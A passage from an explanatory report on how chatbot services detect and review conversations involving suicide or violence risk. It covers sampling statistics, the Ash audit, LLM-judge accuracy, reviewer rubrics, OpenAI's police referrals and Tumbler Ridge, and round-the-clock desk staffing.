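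Reading a sample of unflagged conversations helps very few people. With 5 missed cases among 9,806 conversations, a reviewer who reads 20 a day will find one about every hundred days. The sample is useful because, even if reviewers find nothing, they can put an upper limit on how many cases the detector is missing.

That limit comes from the rule of three. If a random sample of *n* conversations contains no failures, the true failure rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 3/*n*. If a share *p* of all conversations are failures, the chance of finding none in *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and it is smaller still at higher failure rates.

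| Failure rate to rule out | Clean sample needed | Reading time at ten minutes each | Duration at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5% | 600 | 100 hours | 1 month |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 hours | 5 months |
| Above 0.01% | 30,000 | 5,000 hours | More than 4 years |

Even a low upper bound on the rate of missed cases can allow many of them. If 600 unflagged conversations contain no missed case, the rate is below 0.5 per cent, but 0.5 per cent of 9,806 is 49 cases a day. The detector catches 95, so its sensitivity could be as low as 66 per cent. A sample of 3,000 with no missed cases would raise that minimum to about 91 per cent.

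At the true rate of 5 in 9,806, though, a sample of 3,000 would contain one or two missed cases on average, and the chance of finding none is about one in five. If reviewers find one, the upper bound on the rate becomes roughly 4.7/*n*, or 0.16 per cent. A sample of 30,000 would contain about 15 missed cases, which is enough to estimate the rate directly.

The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every real case in the sample. If readers recognise only 80 per cent, a clean sample of 600 provides no more evidence than one of 480. The sample also has to come from a period in which the service stayed the same, so a company that replaces its detector or chatbot after three months has to start counting again.

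Reviewers can find missed cases faster by reading the conversations most likely to contain them. In the invented figures above, 400 of the unflagged conversations score between 0.5 and 0.7, and these contain 4 of the 5 missed cases. Someone who reads 20 of these a day will find a missed case about every five days. Grow Therapy's clinicians similarly favour low-scoring and unusually long conversations. Researchers use the same method to check LLM judges. For example, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) drew 32 replies from each of three groups in which the judge had recorded an uncommon behaviour, and 15 from all the rest.

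Near misses can't replace the random sample, because a detector that wasn't trained on certain slang may score a suicidal message at 0.05, too low to be among them. The two samples also need separate counts. Near misses make up only 4 per cent of unflagged conversations, so finding that 1 per cent of them are real cases doesn't mean that 1 per cent of all unflagged conversations are. For the service in the example, reading 20 random conversations and 20 near misses a day would be a reasonable start and would take just under seven hours. A company can also estimate how many cases it misses by comparing two independent checks of the same conversations.

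### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

Stamatis and colleagues ran one of the largest published checks of this kind. They drew 10,000 random Ash conversations from each of two months, September and December 2025, and had an LLM judge assess each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's safety classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

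| | September | December | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for clinicians to read | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| No suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Confirmed cases | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed cases without crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

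The classifier had missed all 80 confirmed cases, but in 77 of them the chatbot, Ash, had given the user crisis resources in its own replies. The other 3 cases all involved self-harm. In one, the user mentioned "SH" ambiguously at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no crisis line. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without offering any resources, and the user later wrote that the urge to cut had gone away.

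Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38 per cent, or 3 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. But 264 were harmless, so Ash could not have failed in them, and in another 456 the classifier had already responded. In the remaining 80, the classifier had missed a user who was at risk, and the 3 failures give a rate of 3.75 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 1 and 11 per cent.

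Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.38 per cent is the chance that a conversation flagged by the judge is a failure. The 3.75 per cent is how often the chatbot fails to offer help when the classifier has missed the danger, so it is the better figure for judging the chatbot as a second line of defence. Neither figure is the failure rate for all users at risk, which can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 456 conversations caught by the classifier were real cases. The clinicians didn't review those conversations in this part of the audit.

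In the September batch, one positive run out of four was enough to flag a conversation, which produced more false alarms than the clinicians could sustainably read. The team therefore required three positive runs for the December batch. The number of conversations the clinicians read fell from 276 to 68, and the share that were real cases rose from 16 to 51 per cent.

The team used the September data to check which conversations the stricter threshold would have dropped. That month, the judge had flagged 318 conversations in only one or two runs, and none of them was a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate in this group is below about 0.94 per cent, which supports the change. But "failure" here means that a user at risk received no crisis resources, so the 318 may include conversations in which Ash gave a phone number to someone with suicidal thoughts. A company whose reviewers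 try to reach such users would miss them under the stricter threshold, and Stamatis and colleagues don't report how many there were.

The clinicians also read 600 random conversations from the full 20,000 without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found 6 (1 per cent) with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all 6. At the December threshold, the judge had flagged all 6 and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594. Its specificity was therefore 99.2 per cent and its precision 55 per cent, close to those of the invented service.

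A judge that catches six out of six real cases has a measured sensitivity of 100 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 54 to 100. A judge that catches a share *s* of real cases will catch six in a row with probability *s*⁶. If *s* were 80 per cent, it would get a perfect score about one time in four. At 54 per cent, the lower end of the interval, it would do so about one time in forty. To show that a judge catches at least 95 per cent of real cases, the team would need about 60 of them without a miss. At a base rate of 1 per cent, finding that many means reading about 6,000 random conversations, which takes 1,000 hours at ten minutes each.

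For the same reason, the upper limit on the failure rate from this sample is less reassuring than it looks. No failures in 600 conversations means that fewer than 0.5 per cent of all conversations are failures. But only about 1 per cent of conversations involve any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5 per cent would mean that Ash fails in half of those. The sample doesn't suggest that Ash fails nearly that often, but it is too small to rule out a serious problem.

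Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund the research of a fifth, but they report their failures in detail and explain which bounds rest on which sample. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research and who may differ from other users in how distressed they are or how much they trust the app. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because the transcripts are too sensitive to publish.

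### Testing the judge against clinicians

The clinicians in the Ash audit saw only the 600 random conversations and those the LLM judge had flagged. Running the judge four times doesn't provide four independent checks, because the same model with the same instructions may make the same mistake every time. For example, Lyu and colleagues used a version of Meta's Llama model to judge whether replies lacked a crisis resource they should have contained. Sixty-five replies contained the number 988 or 911, which a plain text search would have found, but the judge marked 55 of them as lacking a resource. Its verdicts were identical in all three runs, which used settings that remove most of the randomness. When the team asked only whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, the same model found one in 54 of them.

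How well judges agree with people varies from test to test. Researchers usually correct agreement for chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from guessing. The correction matters when real cases are rare. In the service with 10,000 conversations, software that never flags anything would agree with a perfect reviewer 99 per cent of the time but score 0 after the correction. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an LLM's harm scores for 100 dialogues with the verdicts of two experts. Raw agreement was 78 to 87 per cent, but the corrected scores were only 0.33 to 0.39.

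Other LLM judges agreed with clinicians about as closely as clinicians agreed with one another. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated how chatbots handled 90 simulated conversations, most of which involved some risk of suicide. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and four LLM judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82 against the clinicians' majority view. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 27 clinicians gave a total of 488 ratings of simulated exchanges. An individual clinician's ratings correlated at 0.49 with the LLM judge's and at 0.41 with another clinician's.

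But a judge can agree well overall and still miss a lot of what matters most. The judges that Bentley and colleagues tested detected only 77 to 85 per cent of the chatbot behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful. If a company had used the best one to select conversations for review, about one in seven of the most dangerous answers would have gone unread. The authors and clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test, so they had no obvious reason to make the judges look worse.

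Combining the verdicts of several different models doesn't necessarily work better than using the best one alone. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as judges of 64 chatbot replies to simulated users with psychosis. Measured against the agreed verdict of two human raters, the judges scored 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, and a majority vote of the three scored 0.74.

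Most of these tests used simulated conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used real ones, and two of its authors read every message that an LLM had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked as suicidal (85 per cent), but only 82 of the 133 marked as violent (62 per cent). A company that uses one model to look for several kinds of danger should measure the model's precision for each kind separately. These figures don't measure sensitivity, because the two authors didn't read all the messages that the model had left unmarked.

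The clinicians who serve as the standard may also disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, far below what researchers normally accept, and it was worst for replies about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists prioritized different things, such as safety or keeping the user engaged. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings hides a real difference of opinion.

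The clinicians in Bentley's study agreed much better, perhaps because they filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, while the psychiatrists gave scores out of five. The two studies differ in other ways too, so this isn't certain. Specific questions also make a judge easier to check. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* compared its judge with a human coder question by question and left out the questions on which the two agreed too little. A company can do the same before it lets a judge decide what its reviewers read.

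## Judging a flagged conversation and acting on it

A reviewer at the invented service opens one of the day's 194 flagged conversations. About half of them are harmless, but she doesn't know which ones. She has roughly ten minutes to work out what the user meant, how dangerous the conversation is and who should act on it.

The fullest public description of this procedure at a large company is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained staff review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation of the rules or pass it on for closer review. A few cases get an in-depth investigation, in which staff assess the risk with "structured criteria". OpenAI hasn't published those criteria, so the rubric below is only a suggestion for how a smaller service could write its own.

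### How much to read

A reviewer should start with the whole conversation, including the model's replies, because a user who writes "yes, tonight" may be answering a question about suicide or about dinner. Context can also mislead. A woman who has talked for an hour about losing her job may write that her papers are in order and that she won't be a burden for much longer. The earlier talk makes job applications a natural reading of "papers in order". The second part of her message makes that reading much less likely, but a reviewer who has already settled on a topic may skim past it.

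If the conversation leaves doubt, the reviewer should look at earlier flags on the same account and then at earlier conversations, because mild flags can add up to a serious risk. Britain's Southport Inquiry is examining the murder of three girls at a dance class in July 2024. Other agencies had referred the killer three times to Prevent, the government's counter-extremism programme. According to the Home Office's *The Southport Inquiry* (2026), officials considered each referral individually when they should have seen a cumulative risk. A reviewer who closes three mild flags a few weeks apart without considering them together makes the same mistake. Review software can make this less likely by showing earlier flags next to the new one.

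Reading someone's entire history also exposes a lot that is unrelated to the flag, so it is better to widen the search in steps and have the software log each step with the reviewer's reason for it.

### Present intent, past events and fiction

The reviewer is trying to find out whether the user may do something now or soon. If the user describes an overdose last spring, that history makes the rest of the conversation more worrying, but the reviewer still has to look for what the user says about today.

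Fiction is harder to judge because a novelist's first-person murder scene can look like a real plan that a user is passing off as a story. The most useful signs of a real plan are details that a story doesn't need, such as a classmate's real name, a weapon the user owns or something the user has already bought.

The Indian newspaper Mint, retelling a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a teenager in Texas who asked ChatGPT to role-play a shooting at his school. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of the school and photographs of students. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and employees know of no violence by him since. That outcome doesn't show whether the decision was right. If one in fifty such teenagers went on to attack a school, warning the police would be justified every time, even though the other forty-nine would never have attacked.

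A reviewer should not close a case just because the user hasn't mentioned a target, means or time. OpenAI says its criteria now allow for users who mention none of these but may still be about to commit violence.

### A rubric with severity levels

A written rubric keeps the decision from depending on which reviewer is on shift. The rubric below covers danger to the user and to other people.

| Level | What the conversation shows | What happens next | Who decides |
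|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No danger: a figure of speech, a question about the news, plain fiction | Close the case | Reviewer |
| 1 | Distress or past danger, with no sign of present intent | Check that the model offered suitable help, and leave a note on the account | Reviewer |
| 2 | Possible intent that the reviewer can neither confirm nor rule out | Open earlier conversations and get a second reading | Two reviewers |
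| 3 | Probable intent, but no sign that the user will act within a day | Reach the user or an emergency contact; for threats to others, consider a police referral | Shift lead with a clinician or threat specialist |
| 4 | Signs that the user may act within a day or has already begun | Call emergency services or the police | Reviewer and shift lead, or either alone if the other can't be reached within five minutes |

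Every level needs several example conversations, including some that fall just short of it, because reviewers can agree on the words "probable intent" and still apply them differently. The levels also combine how likely the user is to act with how soon, which a reviewer should judge separately because a plan for next year can be entirely serious. At level 3 the company still has to respond, but it has more time to choose a good response.

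### When a second person should read it

Most companies would want a second reviewer's opinion before they call the police about a customer. The second review catches false alarms but doesn't help users whose cases the first reviewer closed, so someone has to reread closed cases as well.

Rereading a sample of closed conversations takes little time. Suppose reviewers at the invented service wrongly close one in ten of the 95 real cases they receive each day, and correctly close all 99 false alarms. They close about 108 conversations, of which 9 or 10 are real cases. A colleague who rereads 11 of the 108, picked at random, will find about one missed case a day in just under two hours. Reading random unflagged conversations for the same time would find far fewer.

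The second reader shouldn't know what the first one decided, or the second opinion may just repeat the first. If the two disagree, the case should stay at the higher level until a third person settles it. One reviewer should be able to raise a case alone, but lowering it from level 3 or 4 should require two people. Anyone who overrules a reviewer's recommendation should write down why, under their own name.

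### Measuring whether reviewers agree

A company that has two people read the same conversations can check how consistently they apply the rubric. Raw agreement is the share of conversations on which they reach the same verdict. The usual way of correcting it for chance is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

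Suppose two reviewers, A and B, read 100 flagged conversations and then 100 conversations drawn at random from the whole service.

| | Flagged | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "real" | 45 | 1 |
| Only A says "real" | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says "real" | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "harmless" | 45 | 89 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Each reviewer labels half of the flagged conversations "real". If they guessed at that rate, they would both say "real" in 25 per cent of cases and both say "harmless" in another 25 per cent, so chance agreement is 50 per cent. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

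In the random sample, each reviewer marked 6 per cent of conversations as real. Guessing at that rate would produce agreement of 0.06² + 0.94², or about 89 per cent, almost all of it on harmless conversations. The reviewers agreed 90 per cent of the time. Of the 11 conversations that at least one reviewer marked as real, they agreed on only one. A manager who saw only the 90 per cent figure would think the desk was working well.

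With 100 conversations, the kappa of 0.80 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92, and the 0.11 is far less certain because it depends on so few real cases. A company should therefore publish the counts along with the coefficient. For a rubric with five levels, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between levels 0 and 4 as worse than one between 3 and 4.

By the same formula, the 71 to 77 per cent agreement among OpenAI's clinicians corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54, if they used both verdicts equally often. Kappa measures only consistency, so two reviewers with a perfect kappa can still be wrong, for example if both mistake "papers in order" for a remark about job applications.

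### Choosing an action and recording it

OpenAI has a range of sanctions short of a ban, such as blocking a user from sharing certain content. Its *Transparency and content moderation* lists the severity of the violation and any earlier violations among the factors the company weighs, and users can appeal. The company says it has zero tolerance for violence and aims to revoke access immediately, ban the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones.

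A ban keeps the user from getting more help from the model, but it doesn't protect a person the user means to hurt. It also stops the company from seeing what the user says next, and the user may move to another chatbot. A reviewer who bans someone for planning violence should therefore have to answer a separate question on the form about whether anyone outside the company needs to know.

The record should list what the reviewer read, the level chosen, the words that led to it, the time, and anyone who disagreed. It should cover decisions to do nothing in the same detail, since those are the ones people will ask about if something goes wrong. It should also keep the model's half of the conversation. In June 2026 police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old man whom they accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support. Correio Braziliense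 (2026) reports that OpenAI had passed his chat records to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, nobody reading the file could tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or suggested part of the plan.

### Trusted Contact: an alert that the user agrees to in advance

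When the person in danger is the user, OpenAI prefers to tell a friend or relative. In May 2026 it began rolling out an optional feature for this, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026). An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. Either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

Suppose the woman with her papers in order had named her sister as the person to notify, and this time the software flags her message at 11 p.m. ChatGPT first tells her that OpenAI may notify her sister, and suggests ways to reach out to her sister herself. A small team of trained reviewers must then read the exchange before any alert goes out, which OpenAI tries to complete in under an hour. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the sister gets a short message by email, text or app, perhaps by midnight. It gives the general reason for concern and asks her to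 check in, but doesn't include any of the conversation.

OpenAI notifies the user before anyone reads the chat. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user who gets no such notice can assume that no reviewer will see the conversation and no alert will follow. This is unusually open for a review programme, and it gives users a chance to call their trusted contact first. It may also lead some users to stop writing or to choose their words more carefully next time. OpenAI hasn't published anything showing which reaction is more common.

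Getting users' consent in advance removes much of the objection that the company is betraying a confidence, but it leaves out everyone who hasn't signed up. Someone who, like Sophie Rottenberg, tells nobody how bad things are may not want to name a contact either. The announcement gives self-harm as the trigger, but the help page mentions only suicide, so a user who cuts themselves without wanting to die may not be covered.

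Withholding the transcript protects the user's privacy, but the sister then has to guess how urgent the matter is. If she is asleep, she may not see the message until seven in the morning, and she still won't know about the papers. A service could keep the transcript private and let reviewers choose between two messages, one asking the contact to check in today and the other asking them to call now.

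OpenAI says that Trusted Contact isn't an emergency service. In August 2025 it also said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI Says It’s Scanning Users’ ChatGPT Conversations*). As far as OpenAI has disclosed, the strongest step its reviewers take for a suicidal adult is to message the person's trusted contact, who may be asleep.

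No results for Trusted Contact appear to be public, including how many users have enrolled, how many alerts have been sent, and how often reviewers meet the one-hour aim. The nearest evidence concerns ChatGPT's alerts to parents, which also combine software with human review. In the disputed Common Sense Media test, conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders lasted up to an hour, but only a handful of alerts reached the "parents", according to the L.A. Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). That result can't be assumed to hold for Trusted Contact, which is a different feature for adults, but it is a good reason to ask for figures.

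### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented failure of a review desk is OpenAI's handling of Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. Over several days in June 2025, she described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. Canadian authorities say that in February 2026 the 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at a school. About two dozen others were injured, and she killed herself.

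Two weeks later, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O’Leary confirmed that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, yet the company found her second account only after the police had released her name.

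O'Leary also writes that the company had loosened its criteria "several months ago" with the help of mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. She says it would refer the June 2025 account under the new protocol. She promises a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the detection software's thresholds. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

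What happened between the reading and the decision is in dispute. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some of the dozen or so employees who discussed the account saw signs of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. Families of seven victims sued in April 2026, and people who were present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The newer complaints also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators and that Altman ratified the decision. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

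Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision or that investigators report to him. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, who says that neither politics nor public relations plays a part. In the statement OPB quotes, he doesn't say whether the investigators recommended a warning. Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told the Southport Inquiry that experts in the legal team make these judgement calls, according to a summary in HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. OpenAI has not publicly said who made this decision.

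British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI on 21 September. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that every claim is untested and that no court has ever held an AI company to a duty to warn the police.

In June 2025 the software picked the right account out of hundreds of millions, and people read it. The company still warned no one, and the undisputed facts are enough to attribute that failure to the criterion and the people applying it. More reviewers or a more sensitive detector would have changed nothing at that point.

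The requirement that a threat be "imminent" was probably a major reason the company didn't refer the case to the police. The attack came eight months after the flag, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it exactly could have concluded that it wasn't imminent. Requiring imminence excludes the cases in which the police have the most time to act. It would be better for the company to refer every credible threat and use imminence only to decide how quickly to do so.

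If OpenAI had adopted the new criteria before February, it could have reopened the cases it had closed under the old ones, including Van Rootselaar's. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. When a company lowers its threshold, it should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

None of this proves that a referral would have prevented the killings. The police might have visited her and found no grounds to act.

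### How readily to warn the police

OpenAI's staff had also disagreed about when to notify the authorities in general. According to Mint, employees from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met in the summer of 2025 to review about ten cases and agree on criteria. The investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often than the then usual 15 to 30 times a year. The legal team, reportedly echoing Altman, argued for more privacy.

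The best argument for referring more conversations to the police is that a chat company has only some of the relevant information about a user. Van Rootselaar had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, and neither company could see what the other had. The police can combine information from different sources, as they did in the case of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida.

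Zhou began telling ChatGPT about his former girlfriend in March 2026. Over about two months he described plans to wait for her outside her gym and shoot her if she refused to take him back, according to court documents cited in NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*. An OpenAI employee read the flagged chats before the company alerted the FBI, according to the Ukrainian-language site bzh.life, which cites the German newspaper Bild. The FBI passed two months of chats to the county sheriff's office, and deputies went to check on the woman. She had been too afraid to report his messages but had kept screenshots. Detectives compared the screenshots with the chats, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*, and deputies arrested Zhou on 29 May, six days after the FBI's tip.

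Zhou pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a communications device. The judge gave him eight years of probation without entering a conviction, a deal the woman had agreed to. He must wear an ankle monitor for the first two years and stay away from firearms, according to Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend*. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out his plans, but he had been sending threats to a real person, and a reviewer at OpenAI could not have confirmed that from the chats alone.

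Privacy is the main argument against reporting conversations to the police. People tell a chatbot things because they believe nobody will act on them, and some would stop if a dark remark could bring officers to the door. If they then told nobody, that could also lead to deaths. OpenAI has also pointed out that an unannounced police visit distresses a young person and their family. Al-Sibai argues that police checks on people in a mental health crisis often do more harm than good, because most officers aren't properly trained for them.

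Any criterion for referring users to the police will flag some harmless people or miss some future attackers. Suppose that 10,000 users a year write something that alarms a reviewer, and 20 of them will go on to attack someone. Referring them all would draw police attention to 9,980 people who would never have hurt anyone. A stricter criterion that picks out 500 users, including 10 of the future attackers, would spare 9,490 harmless people but miss the other 10 attackers. If a company refers everyone, the police may stop reading its referrals. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that reporting every piece of hate speech YouTube removes would be impractical, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. But hate speech is a far broader category than plans to kill someone, so his argument supports a narrow criterion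 more than it supports OpenAI's old one.

Police who receive a referral also don't have to start by visiting the user. In the Zhou case the deputies went to the possible victim first, and in other cases police could first check whether the user owns a gun or has a record of violence. That makes a wider criterion for referral easier to defend for threats against identifiable people or places, provided that a trained person has read the whole conversation. It is much harder to defend for angry or morbid talk with no sign of a target.

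### What a count of referrals can tell us

OpenAI now seems to refer many more cases to law enforcement than it used to. On 30 October 2026 it announced that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least about 27 times the 15 to 30 that the Wall Street Journal reported. The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from unnamed sources and the two figures may not measure the same thing.

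According to the post, the referrals help disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, which reproduces much of the post in French, shows that OpenAI supports this claim with two links and no further figures. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) followed the links. One leads to a report on the Brazilian father, whom the authorities held for 54 days and released in August with an electronic bracelet. The other leads to a report on a stalking case in South Palm Beach, where Zhou lived, so it is probably his. Police had arrested both the father and Zhou by the end of June, so if the second case is Zhou's, neither example comes from the quarter OpenAI was counting.

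Even with better examples, a count of 200 referrals does not measure accuracy. Precision and sensitivity also depend on how many of the referrals concerned a real threat and how many real threats nobody referred. Two desks could each report 200 referrals with very different accuracy. If 150 of the first desk's referrals concerned real threats and there were 160 real threats in total, its precision would be 75 per cent and its sensitivity 94 per cent. If 20 of the second desk's did and there were 400 real threats in total, the figures would be 10 and 5 per cent.

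Rijo notes that the post doesn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI publishes this kind of detail for data requests from governments. It reports that in the second half of 2025 it received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in 62 of them. It received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in one.

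OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but it hasn't said which figures the report will contain. The most useful would be the number of cases that reached an in-depth investigation, the share that reviewers referred to the police, and what the police found. The police won't always share their findings, so the report should count the cases whose outcome is unknown. It should also list every serious attack, like the one in Tumbler Ridge, by a user whose account the company had flagged but not referred. Otherwise the public would learn of these cases only from a newspaper or a lawsuit.

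## Staffing a desk around the clock and paying for it

If a service promises to open every urgent flag within an hour, it needs a reviewer on duty at all times, including nights and public holidays. The company has to employ several times as many reviewers as it needs on duty at once, because each person works only a fraction of the 168 hours in a week.

### From seats to employees

A seat is a place at the desk that one reviewer fills at a time. The company pays a full-time reviewer for 40 hours a week, or 2,080 a year, but she spends some of them away from the desk. Suppose she has six weeks of leave and public holidays and two weeks of illness a year, and in each of the remaining 44 weeks spends five hours on breaks and two on training. She is then away for 628 hours, or about 30 per cent of her paid time. Planners call this share shrinkage. It leaves her an average of 28 desk hours a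 week.

A week has 168 hours. If each full-time worker spends 28 hours a week at the desk, keeping one seat open all week takes 168 / 28 = 6 full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the paid hours of one full-time worker. If shrinkage, the share of paid hours spent away from the desk, is 40 per cent, each worker gives only 24 desk hours and each seat needs 7 FTE.

The hypothetical service gets 194 flagged conversations a day. At ten minutes each, they take 32 hours to read. One seat provides only 24 hours a day, so the service needs two seats, which take 12 FTE to staff. Reviewers then spend 32 of their 48 daily desk hours on flags, an occupancy of 67 per cent.

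Reviewers can use some of the other 16 hours for non-urgent reading. The daily sample of 20 random conversations and 20 near misses takes just under seven hours, and rereading 11 closed cases takes nearly two. A reviewer can put this work aside whenever a new flag arrives.

Employing twelve people doesn't guarantee that two are always at the desk. The calculation includes time for breaks, but someone still has to cover them. If one of two reviewers takes an hour for lunch, the other can read only six of the about eight flags that arrive. Staggered shifts can solve this if the extra person is working when others take their breaks.

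### How long a flag waits

With 16 spare hours a day, one might expect every flag to be read at once. But flags arrive irregularly, and sometimes five come within ten minutes. The standard tool for estimating the wait is the Erlang C formula, named after Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. It needs three inputs:

- λ, the number of flags that arrive per hour (here 194 / 24, or 8.08)
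- μ, the number of flags one reviewer can handle per hour (here 6)
- c, the number of reviewers on duty (here 2)

From these, one calculates the load *a* = λ/μ, which is the average number of reviewers the flags keep busy, and the occupancy ρ = *a*/c. The probability that a new flag finds every reviewer busy is

P(wait) = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) / (1 − ρ).

The mean wait is P(wait) / (cμ − λ), and the share of flags that wait longer than *t* hours is P(wait) × e^(−(cμ − λ)t).

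For the invented service, *a* is 1.35, ρ is 0.67 and B is 2.78. P(wait) is 2.78 / (1 + 1.35 + 2.78), so 54 per cent of flags wait even though reviewers are free a third of the time. The mean wait is 0.54 / (12 − 8.08) hours, or about 8 minutes. About 1 per cent of flags wait longer than an hour.

The table also shows what happens if flags arrive twice as fast at night.

| Flags an hour | Reviewers | Occupancy | Mean wait | Waiting over an hour |
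|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | 1 | Over 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 8.1 | 2 | 67% | 8 minutes | 1% |
| 8.1 | 3 | 45% | 1 minute | Almost none |
| 16.2 | 2 | Over 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 16.2 | 3 | 90% | 27 minutes | 13% |
| 16.2 | 4 | 67% | 3 minutes | Almost none |

Two reviewers can handle 12 flags an hour. If 16 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by about 4 an hour, and 33 flags are waiting after an eight-hour night. The last of them will wait nearly three hours. If the rate returns to normal at 7 a.m., the day shift won't clear the backlog until mid-afternoon.

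A third seat for those eight hours adds 56 desk hours a week, or 2 FTE. With three reviewers the queue no longer grows without limit, but one flag in eight still waits longer than an hour. Meeting the one-hour target reliably on such nights takes four reviewers. They are no busier than two reviewers on an ordinary day, but flags wait 3 minutes instead of 8 because all four are less likely to be occupied at once.

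For the same reason, a small desk should avoid splitting its queue. If one reviewer reads only flags about self-harm and the other only flags about threats, and each gets half the flags, the mean wait rises from 8 to 21 minutes and about one flag in ten waits over an hour.

All these figures assume that flags arrive independently of one another, that handling times follow an exponential distribution with a ten-minute average, and that reviewers take the oldest flag first. Waits would be about half as long if every flag took exactly ten minutes, and longer if a news event set off many flags at once. The formula also assumes that the queue has had time to settle, which takes longer than one night at 90 per cent occupancy. If three reviewers started the night with a short queue, wait times would therefore be somewhat shorter than the table suggests.

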